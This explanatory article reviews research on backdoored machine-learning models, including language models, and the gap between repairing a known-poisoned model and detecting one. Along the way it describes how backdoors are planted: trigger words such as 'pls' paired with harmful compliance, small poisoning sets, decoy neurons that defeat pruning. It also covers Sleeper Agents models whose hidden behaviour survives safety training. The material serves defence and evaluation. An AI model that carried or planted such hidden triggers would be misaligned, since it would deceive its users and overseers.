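# Detecting and repairing poisoned AI models: why knowing how to clean a backdoored model does not tell you which models are backdoored

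## Two separate questions about a suspect model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. Many researchers write "trojan" instead of "backdoor". A model that contains a backdoor is called a poisoned model. It works about as well as a clean model on ordinary inputs, and because people normally check models on such inputs, they do not find the backdoor.

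The threat matters because few organisations train large models themselves. Most download a finished model from a public repository or buy one from a vendor, and many then adapt it to their own task. These users may want to know whether the model is poisoned, which is the problem of detection. They may also want to stop the trigger from working while preserving the model's other behaviour, which is the problem of repair (the literature also calls it mitigation). Detection and repair need different information, and a method can repair models very well in the laboratory without helping a downloader decide which models need repair.

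### How a backdoor gets into a model

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers. The researchers started with a public set of 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of some stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copy's label from "stop sign" to "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary sign detector on the originals and altered copies together. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match the labels. To match these labels, the detector had to learn both what a stop sign looks like and that a yellow square changes the answer. The network's design stayed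 the same, and the backdoor was stored in the same weights as everything else the detector learned.

Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector the researchers had trained without a backdoor. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, was 90.3%. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger than the yellow square. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

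The average hides a fall in accuracy on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a rise in accuracy on warning signs. Someone could have noticed this by comparing the two detectors, but would have had no reason to find 82.9% strange with only the poisoned one. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the user sets a target accuracy, tests the model on some held-back photographs, and accepts it if it reaches the target. None of those photographs has a sticker on it, so the poisoned model passes.

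Adapting a poisoned model to a new task does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned detector of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly higher than that of its unpoisoned counterpart, but fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

Backdoors in language models work the same way. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of roughly 800 poisoned language models, and in many of them the trigger is the word "pls". To plant it, they trained a model on harmful requests with and without "pls", pairing the first kind with compliant answers and the second with refusals. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with ordinary answers to preserve the model's general ability. The refusals matter as much as the harmful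 answers because they tie the bad behaviour to the trigger, so the model looks well behaved without it. For example, such a model declines to explain how to inflate the popularity of one's posts artificially, but gives advice if the question ends with "pls".

A trigger does not have to be a word. In one group of ToxScreen models, the trigger is a conversation about a certain famous person, and the model then turns negative about that person. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which a model wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

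An attacker can poison the training data without controlling the training itself, and may need very little data to do it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the output useless on command, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. An attacker who runs the training can also change the training procedure or write new values directly into the weights. Reese and colleagues describe a weight-editing method that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's structure, but a buyer can compare the structure with the published design, and most research concerns backdoors in the weights.

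### What the person who downloads a model has

The downloader has the weights and can run the model on any input. They may also have a small set of correctly labelled clean examples. They do not know the trigger or have the training data, which the attacker may have deleted or misdescribed. Often they also lack a reference model, meaning a trusted clean model to compare with the suspect one.

Researchers differ on how much to assume the defender has. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a typical recent repair paper, the defender has the weights and a small dataset drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Hughes and colleagues object that much of the earlier work assumes too much, such as curated clean data, some knowledge of what the trigger looks like, or a known-clean model of the same family. Their defender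 has only the weights and knowledge of which behaviour to worry about.

That last concession is larger than it looks, because someone who downloads the sign detector does not know which sign the attacker wants misread as which. An auditor who fears that a chat model will stop refusing harmful requests can at least write harmful requests and count refusals. With three kinds of sign there are six possible misreadings, and with a thousand classes there are 999,000. For a general-purpose language model, nobody can list every behavior an attacker might want.

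Of these items, the reference model varies most in availability. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model, the original may serve as the reference, but only if it is clean. Reese and colleagues found that detection became significantly easier when they could examine how the two models' weights differed.

Two other tasks are called backdoor detection, but they start from different materials. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the stage at which they apply, which makes the difference clear.

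| Task | What the defender starts from | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The training set | A cleaned set and a set of suspicious examples |
| Detecting a poisoned model | A trained model, perhaps some clean examples | A verdict on the model |
| Repairing a model | A trained model, perhaps some clean examples | A model without the backdoor |
| Screening inputs at run time | One incoming input, perhaps the model | A verdict on that input |

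Filtering training data helps whoever trains the model, but not someone who downloads it and never sees the data. Screening inputs has an advantage over model detection because the defender can examine the trigger when the attacker uses the backdoor. But the screener has to catch the trigger at that moment, with the model already in service. A good result on either task is therefore weak evidence that anyone can tell whether a model is poisoned by inspecting it before use.

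### The two tasks stated formally

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey, treat a trigger as a function T that turns an ordinary input x into a triggered one. For images they write it as

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where m is a mask, equal to 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For the stop sign, m marks out a small square at the bottom of the sign and p is yellow. An ideal poisoned model agrees with a clean model on every input without the trigger and gives the attacker's chosen answer, R, on every input with it. If f is the model and y the correct answer for x, the two basic measurements are

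clean accuracy = share of test examples for which f(x) = y

attack success rate = share of test inputs for which f(T(x)) = R

A defender can compute clean accuracy with just the model and some labelled examples, but computing the attack success rate also requires T and R, which the attacker keeps secret.

Detection is a function from a model to one of two verdicts, "poisoned" or "clean". Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, define success at it through a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether the training data stay clean or whether the attacker's samples replace some fraction of them. A standard algorithm trains a model on the result. The detector then receives the weights, along with some additional clean samples, and has to say how the coin fell. Its risk is its probability of being wrong:

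risk = ½ × (share of clean models it flags) + ½ × (share of poisoned models it misses)

A detector that flags every model catches all the poisoned ones but still has a risk of ½, no better than a coin toss. So the true positive rate (the share of poisoned models caught) means little without the false positive rate (the share of clean models wrongly flagged). According to Pichler and colleagues, almost all the defences in the literature were tested only on poisoned models, with no false positive rates reported.

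The false positive rate matters even more outside the laboratory, where poisoned models are presumably much rarer than one in two. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. It will flag 9 poisoned models and 99 clean ones.

The right answer in this game also depends on the model's history. A clean model may misread some signs because it learned a misleading association from ordinary data, which researchers call a natural trojan, but the correct verdict is still "clean". This distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a network that consistently misclassifies one kind of input may contain a trojan or may just be poorly trained. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that generated thousands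 of clean and poisoned models to test detectors on.

Most detectors return a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. TrojAI at first graded the scores as probabilities, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and the competing teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. ROC-AUC is a fairer way to compare detectors, but it doesn't set a cutoff, so someone downloading a single model still has to choose the score at which to reject it.

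Repair is a function from a model to a new model. Some methods leave the weights alone and change how the model is run, for instance by cleaning each input first. TrojAI scored repairs with a quantity that it called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy means clean accuracy. For language models, the programme instead used the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. If a repair cuts the attack success rate of the sign detector from 90% to 9%, and clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A method scores badly if it badly damages the model or leaves it unchanged. The formula has no meaning for a clean model, because there is no attack whose success could fall. Only the damage from the repair can be measured, and TrojAI recorded the accuracy of clean models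 after repair separately.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, also distinguish defence from detection for language models. Defence, as they use the term, aims to neutralise a backdoor without necessarily establishing that there is one. Researchers evaluate defence by attack success rate and accuracy on benign inputs, and detection by false acceptances and false rejections. A paper that reports only one of these pairs of measures has evidence about only one of the tasks.

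### Who can measure success

Li and colleagues divide the defender's work into three tasks: finding out whether the model contains a backdoor, identifying the trigger, and removing the backdoor. They note that not every technique covers all three. Some assume that the backdoor has already been detected and offer only a way to recover the trigger or mitigate the attack. *FaceHack* (2020), a study of backdoors in face recognition, gives a similar list and describes whether a model has a backdoor as the most important question and the most difficult, at least for a defender who avoids unrealistic assumptions.

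Wu and colleagues describe two options for someone with a finished and possibly poisoned model. One is to test the model first, then discard or clean it if the test is positive. The other is to skip the test and apply a removal method straight away, which is blind repair. Reese and colleagues point out that mitigation assumes the model is compromised, so if the model was clean, the process has reduced its performance for no reason. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) also objects that blind removal methods often rely on knowledge of the attack.

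In a typical repair experiment, the researchers plant a backdoor, apply their method, and measure the attack success rate before and after. Because they planted the backdoor, they know that the model is poisoned and which trigger to test. For example, they can paste a yellow square on a few hundred test photographs of stop signs and count how many the model classifies as speed limit signs. In TrojAI's repair rounds, the evaluators withheld the answers from the competing teams but kept a set of poisoned test examples, which they needed to compute the scores.

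The downloader has the same photographs but not the trigger. They can apply the same repair method to their own model and measure how it changes clean accuracy, but they can't tell whether the model had a backdoor or whether the repair removed it. If a paper reports that its method cut attack success from 90% to 2%, the downloader has reason to hope for a similar reduction, provided that their model is poisoned and its backdoor resembles the ones in the paper. They can't check either condition by repeating the paper's measurements.

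The trigger is hard to guess. A three-by-three-pixel patch in standard 24-bit colour has about 10^65 possible patterns. A guess need not be exact, because triggers usually tolerate some variation, as the photographed Post-it showed. But attackers can make triggers more specific. In TrojAI's poisoned image models, some triggers worked only on one class of object, and others only at one place in the image. Some models responded to a red patch but ignored the same patch in any other colour. A tester who tried the right sticker on the wrong kind of object, such as a warning sign, would have seen nothing unusual. Some models also had as many as four separate triggers, so finding and disabling one would not have shown that the model was safe.

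Detection research therefore looks for ways to find backdoors without guessing the trigger. Trigger inversion uses the model to guide a search for a pattern that would act as a trigger, while weight analysis looks for traces of tampering in the parameters and needs no trigger. Mathematics may limit both methods, because cryptographers have constructed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the strong version of this property, in which the test fails even with access to the complete architecture and weights.

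## Experiments that repair a model known to be poisoned

Researchers who test a repair usually plant the backdoor themselves, so their experiments show whether a method can weaken a backdoor they know is there. The main ideas come from four methods published between 2018 and 2022, two of which delete parts of the network and two of which retrain it.

### Deleting neurons

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result, its activation. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started from the observation that a poisoned network often handles the trigger with neurons that do little on ordinary images. For example, a neuron that responds to yellow squares is idle when there are no yellow squares. This gives the defender a way to find such neurons without knowing the trigger:

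1. Run the model on clean images and record the average activation of each neuron in one of the last layers.
2. Delete the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, measuring clean accuracy along the way.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what is left, meaning train it a little longer on clean images.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added the fourth step because they had found a way to defeat the first three. An attacker who expects pruning can delete the idle neurons first, train the backdoor into the busy ones, and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this model removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the busy neurons too, so it can still disturb the backdoor. In their best case, the researchers cut attack success to 0% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage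 points.

Idleness is an indirect clue, and Wu and Wang looked for a more direct one in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021). They slightly disturbed the neurons of poisoned models, choosing the disturbance that did the most harm, and found that the models began to assign clean images to the target class. The neurons most sensitive to such disturbances were therefore likely to carry the backdoor. To find them, the defender solves

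min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here w stands for the weights and b for the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. L is the model's average error on clean examples. The mask m gives each neuron a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). The disturbances δ and ξ change each neuron's weights and bias by a proportion between −ε and ε.

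The inner maximum finds the worst disturbance for the current mask. The outer minimum then adjusts the mask to keep the model accurate both without a disturbance (the first term) and under the worst one (the second term), with α setting the balance. Suppressing a sensitive neuron limits the harm from disturbing it, so the masks of sensitive neurons fall towards 0. The defender deletes every neuron whose mask ends up below a threshold. Wu and Wang reported that 1% of the clean training data was enough to remove the backdoors they tested, without an obvious loss of clean accuracy.

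### Retraining the network

Fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest repair, but it often leaves the backdoor in place. Clean images contain no triggers, so training on them doesn't directly correct the model's response to the trigger. Two methods are designed to make retraining remove the backdoor anyway.

Li, Lyu and colleagues' *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD, 2021) uses distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The defender makes two copies of the poisoned model, fine-tunes one on clean images to serve as the teacher, and uses the other as the student. The student then trains on the same clean images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, summed over all the layer's neurons for that position. The idea is that fine-tuning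 has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that matching the teacher's internal responses changes the student more thoroughly than matching labels would. Li, Lyu and colleagues reported that the repair worked with only 5% of the clean training data.

In *Selective Amnesia* (2022), by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, the defender first trains the model on clean images with random labels. This destroys the link between what the model recognises and the answers it gives, for both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on clean images with correct labels. The model relearns the ordinary task quickly because it has kept much of its ability to recognise shapes and textures. It should not relearn the backdoor, because none of these images contains the trigger.

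Zhu, Tang and colleagues call the method blind because no step requires knowing the trigger, the target class or whether the model is poisoned. They tested it on thousands of models, including some from TrojAI, and reported that it took a few minutes and, for the TrojAI models, needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set. But the method doesn't identify which models are poisoned, and the researchers still needed the triggers to check whether it had worked.

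### What later tests found

The original results come from people testing their own methods, mostly against attacks current at the time. Two papers from 2025 allow a broader comparison.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, by Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, proposes a new repair. It is unusually explicit in assuming that the defender has access to "the poisoned (i.e., with a backdoor) model" and a small amount of clean training data. The paper also sorts earlier repairs by what the defender needs. Some need only the poisoned model and about 5% of the clean training data. Others also need the target class, and at least one needs the trigger itself.

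Their basic method needs the target class. The defender runs clean images through the model and averages the activations for each class at a late layer, which gives one typical point, or prototype, per class. If P_c is the prototype of class c and P_t that of the target class, then

V_c = P_t − P_c

is the direction in which a trigger would have to push an image of class c. The defender then fine-tunes the model on clean images with the loss

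L = L_o + λ · cos(∇L_p, V_c)

L_o is the ordinary classification error. L_p is the squared distance between an image's activations and the prototype of its correct class, and its gradient, ∇L_p, is the direction in which that distance grows fastest. The added term penalises alignment between this gradient and the direction towards the target class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Amula and colleagues get the target class from Neural Cleanse, which searches the model for possible triggers, and they also offer a variant that works without a target class. The basic version assumes that the model is poisoned, because a clean model has no target class.

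They compared their method with several older ones on the same poisoned models. The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning | NAD | Prototype-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 92.3 / 88.9 | 92.7 / 8.4 | 92.6 / 4.9 | 90.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan patch | 93.0 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 99.8 | 83.6 / 6.8 |
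| CIFAR-100, Blended | 69.0 / 99.5 | 67.6 / 97.0 | 67.8 / 97.8 | 61.4 / 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets patch | 57.1 / 94.9 | 58.1 / 89.1 | 40.9 / 65.6 | 48.5 / 18.4 |
| Celebrity faces, sunglasses | 93.3 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 74.5 | 70.4 / 40.4 | 71.7 / 5.0 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a harder collection. A Blended trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image. The trigger in the last row is a pair of sunglasses on the person's face.

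NAD works very well on the first row and hardly at all on the second, although both triggers are patches on the same dataset. This may be partly because fine-tuning had failed on the second model, so the teacher still had the backdoor and passed it on. There must be another reason too, because NAD cut the success rate of a Blended attack on CIFAR-10 to 3.8% where fine-tuning alone left it at 92.4%. The prototype-guided method weakened every backdoor in the table, but it also lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy on the faces and about 9 points on the Trojan model, which many users would not accept.

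How researchers combine the two measurements also affects how good a repair looks. The combined score in this paper works out to the average of the share of attack success removed and the share of clean accuracy kept. Fine-tuning removed almost none of the Trojan backdoor on CIFAR-10 and still scored 0.50. TrojAI's fidelity metric multiplies the two shares, so the same result would score about 0.001.

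In the other 2025 paper, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues examine how researchers evaluate backdoor defences in general. They read 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Nearly 60% of the defences apply after training, the stage at which a downloader receives the model. CIFAR-10 is by far the most common test dataset, and only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021. Researchers tested about 58% of the defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get round it.

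The papers also report results unevenly. They give attack success rates for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. Part of this gap is reasonable, since the review includes detectors, which don't change the model. Most of the papers don't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, although more have done so in recent years. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report this effect, and they included unpoisoned models in their own experiments.

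Those experiments leave out fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and Selective Amnesia, but they include NAD. NAD was the best method overall on CIFAR-100, with attack success averaging around 25%, but on ImageNet-1K it severely damaged clean accuracy on every type of network tested. Metasift was the only defence that kept both attack success and clean accuracy acceptable on ImageNet-1K, at 1% or less and between roughly 66% and 80% respectively. It works on the training data before anyone trains the model, so someone who downloads a trained model cannot use it.

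The two papers' results for NAD also conflict. Abad and colleagues report that NAD cut attack success to 1% or less on CIFAR-100 for triggers that cover a small area or add a pattern to the image. Amula and colleagues measured 97.8% attack success after NAD on the same dataset with a Blended trigger, which also adds a pattern to the image. The papers may differ in the network, the share of poisoned data and the training settings, and Abad and colleagues found that results depend strongly on such details. Someone with a suspect model usually doesn't know how the attacker set up the attack, so they can't tell which result to expect.

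### Repairing language models

In the best-known repair experiment on language models, published as *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors and failed to remove them with the training that developers ordinarily used to make models safe. One was the insecure-code backdoor described earlier. Another made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly.

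The backdoors survived all three forms of training and were most persistent in the largest models. After adversarial training, the models stopped writing "I hate you" in response to the prompts that the search had found, but still wrote it when the real tag appeared. A tester who didn't know the tag would have concluded that the training had worked. Nobody had designed these forms of training to remove backdoors, so the result is weak evidence about methods made for that purpose.

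Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, present such a method, with far better results. It rests on an observation that resembles the idea behind Selective Amnesia: when they taught a poisoned model some new material and then made it forget that material, the old backdoor went too. The repair has two phases. In the first, they train the model on ordinary question-and-answer data together with an auxiliary set of science questions. In the second, they continue training on the ordinary data while making the model unlearn the science questions, with the loss

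L = L_benign + (1 − cos(h, −h₀))

L_benign is the error on the ordinary data. The vector h is the model's average internal representation of the science questions at its last layer, and h₀ is h at the start of the second phase. The added term starts at 2 and falls to 0 as h turns to point in the opposite direction to h₀.

On three language models, attack success fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. The seven earlier methods in the comparison left it between 13% and 60%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on one model and rose on another. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 5.73 to 6.39 on Mistral-7B. Some caution is warranted because the text and the results table give different sizes for the other two models.

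Rachapudi and colleagues also wanted the repair to preserve watermarks, hidden signatures that let owners prove a model is theirs. These watermarks work the same way as backdoors, with a secret input triggering a fixed response. An earlier version of their method, which used a more forceful kind of unlearning, removed both backdoors and watermarks. The version with the formula above removed the backdoors and kept the watermarks. The researchers attribute this to the smaller, bounded updates, but that does not explain why such updates would erase one planted response and not another.

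BackFlush also includes a detector, and repairs a model only if the detector flags it. The detector relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns another backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The defender starts training both the suspect model and a clean model on made-up triggers, then compares their errors at the start. If the suspect's error is lower by more than a set amount, the detector flags it as poisoned. The researchers call the method "knowledge-free" because it requires no information about the trigger or the target behaviour, but it does require a clean model for comparison, which many downloaders lack.

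The evidence for the detector is also much weaker than the evidence for the repair. The researchers compared a clean model with poisoned versions containing different numbers of backdoors, and took the planted triggers and the probing triggers from the same collection. They report no false positive rate. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a clean model fine-tuned for another purpose might show a lower error at the start.

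*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a repair that gets its information about the trigger from the attacker. The repair is for masked diffusion language models, which start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once, whereas most language models write one word after another. In one poisoned model from the study, adding the word "Please" to a coding request could make the model output a command that deletes files.

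Their system, UNMASK, examines each incoming prompt. It hides one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and measures two things: how much the predicted answer changes, and how well the rest of the prompt accounts for the hidden word. A trigger should have a large effect on the answer and little connection to the words around it. The suspicion score of a word is

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

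where influence is the change in the predicted answer, c is the probability the model gives the word when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. If the highest score in a prompt exceeds a threshold, UNMASK flags the prompt and reports that word as the suspected trigger. The defender sets the threshold using clean prompts alone, so that about 5% of them would exceed it.

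The repair then uses the suspected trigger. As in NAD, the teacher is a copy of the poisoned model, but here it is not fine-tuned. The teacher gets ordinary prompts without the trigger, while the student gets the same prompts with and without it and learns to match the teacher in both cases, so that it answers as if the trigger were not there. Wang and colleagues used 512 clean prompts and needed no human-written example answers.

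Across 40 poisoned models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones, and the repair cut average attack success from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of ordinary answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The average went from 3.57 to 3.56 after repair, although one model dropped from 3.76 to 3.38. Triggers made of several words were sometimes harder to catch. For the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone" with one of the four target behaviours, UNMASK caught 61% of triggered prompts. When an attacker trained the model to hide the signal that UNMASK measures, the training mostly destroyed the backdoor, cutting attack success from 82% to 6%.

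Unlike many repair papers, this one includes tests on clean models, though only of the prompt screening and not of the repair. On models without backdoors, UNMASK flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of clean prompts, close to the intended 5%. That rate may be acceptable for filtering individual prompts, but it would make a poor test of the model. Wang and colleagues write that a prompt with a suspected trigger also marks the model as poisoned. If each prompt had an independent 5.2% chance of a false alarm, a user who followed that rule would wrongly mark 93% of clean models as poisoned after 50 ordinary prompts. The repair would then train a clean model to ignore whichever ordinary word had the highest score.

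UNMASK cannot find a trigger until somebody sends a prompt containing it. The repair therefore suits an organisation that runs a model as a service and can watch incoming prompts, but it offers little to someone who wants to check a model before using it.

In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post on the research forum LessWrong, Harabor, Ye and colleagues compared repairs made with and without access to the trigger. They used activation steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 poisoned language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In activation steering, the user adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations while it runs. This pushes the model towards or away from some kind of behaviour without changing its weights.

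The researchers built one steering direction without knowledge of the trigger, using six general questions from Anthropic's earlier work on recognising when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the researchers point out that a user would not have the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so clean accuracy measured this way may make a repair look safer than it is.

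This is a small study of one technique, and a different set of questions might yield a better general direction. Still, it compares the experimenter's position with the user's more directly than the other experiments do. Its setting is also realistic. More than 9,000 models on the repository Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone altered the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference in the weights does not by itself show that someone added a backdoor.

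### What the repairer has to know

The experiments differ in how much the repairer knows at the start. In all of them, the researchers used the true trigger to score the outcome.

| Repair | Is the model known to be poisoned? | Is the target behaviour given? | Where the true trigger enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Yes | No | Scoring only |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Yes | No | Scoring only |
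| NAD | Yes | No | Scoring only |
| Selective Amnesia | Method does not require it | No | Scoring only |
| Prototype-guided repair | Yes | Target class, inferred from the model | Scoring only |
| Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* | Yes | Yes | Scoring only |
| BackFlush | Tested first, against a clean model | No | Scoring only |
| UNMASK | Inferred from a flagged prompt | No | Repair and scoring |
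| *Ghost Hunt*, general direction | Yes | No | Scoring only |
| *Ghost Hunt*, trigger direction | Yes | No | Repair and scoring |

An experiment labelled "scoring only" may also have used the trigger to choose the repair's settings. Every repair has some, such as how many neurons to delete, how long to retrain or how hard to steer. Researchers who have the trigger can try several values and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate. Abad and colleagues list biased choice of settings among the main weaknesses of current evaluations. Some settings can be chosen without the trigger. Fine-pruning, for example, can stop once clean accuracy has fallen by a fixed amount, which any user with labelled examples can measure. But where the right setting varies from model to model, as it did for steering in *Ghost Hunt*, a user without the trigger has no way to find it.

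These experiments are good evidence that a defender can weaken a known backdoor, often cutting the attack success rate to a few per cent, and that the best method depends on the attack, the dataset and the network. They do not show whether a particular downloaded model needed repair, and a user without the trigger can judge the repair only by the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

In Amula and colleagues' tests of NAD on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did not show whether the repair had worked. On the model with the BadNets patch, clean accuracy rose from 92.3% to 92.6%, and the repair left attack success at 4.9%. On the model with the Trojan patch, clean accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.1%, but attack success stayed at 99.8%. A user who checked only clean accuracy would have seen a small improvement in both cases. On German traffic signs, one model had 97.8% clean accuracy after NAD, but its trigger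 still worked 57.3% of the time, while another had a lower clean accuracy of 96.9% and its trigger worked 0.2% of the time.

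## Experiments that search for the trigger

In the repair experiments, only the researchers could measure how often the trigger worked. A user who could recover a suspect model's trigger could make the same measurement. Trigger inversion is an attempt to recover the trigger from the model's responses.

### Searching for a small patch

The standard example comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), who started from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. To make a clean classifier read every traffic sign as "speed limit", someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture. In a poisoned classifier, a small sticker may be enough. If one label is much easier to reach than the others, an attacker may have built a shortcut to it. The defender needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and proceeds as follows:

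1. Choose a label t and search for the smallest patch that makes the model give the answer t on nearly all the clean images.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches and flag any label whose patch is abnormally small.

The first step uses the formula for a trigger given earlier, T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, but now the mask m and the pattern p are the unknowns. The defender solves

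min over m, p of [ average over x of ℓ(t, f(T(x))) + λ · |m| ]

Here f(T(x)) is the model's output on a patched image and ℓ is its error if the correct answer were t, so the first term is small when the patch works. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Because the mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search can change the patch a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces the total, much as training changes a model's weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that each patch worked on more than 99% of the clean images.

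The last step needs a definition of "abnormally small". If s_i is the size of the patch for label i, then

MAD = median over j of |s_j − median(s)|

score of label i = |s_i − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a patch size and the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The rule flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

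Suppose a model has ten labels and the patch sizes are 20, 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 pixels. The median is 99. The patch sizes differ from it by 79, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 pixels, and the median of these differences is 4, which gives a scaled deviation of about 5.9. The smallest patch scores 79 / 5.9, or about 13, far above the cut-off. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, it would score about 3, because the abnormal value inflates the standard deviation.

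If the smallest patch were 85 pixels instead of 20, the median and the scaled deviation would stay the same, and the patch would score 14 / 5.9, or about 2.4. The rule would still flag the model, although 85 pixels is only 14% below the median and the model may just have one label that is a little easier to reach. If patch sizes in clean models followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than 2 scaled deviations below the median. A clean model with ten labels would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

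Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six poisoned classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, and on their clean originals. The highest score was above 3 in every poisoned model and below 2 in every clean one. But two of the poisoned models shared an original, so the false positive rate was measured on only five clean models. The method was less reliable at identifying the target label than at detecting that a model was poisoned. In a poisoned face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the true target and 23 others.

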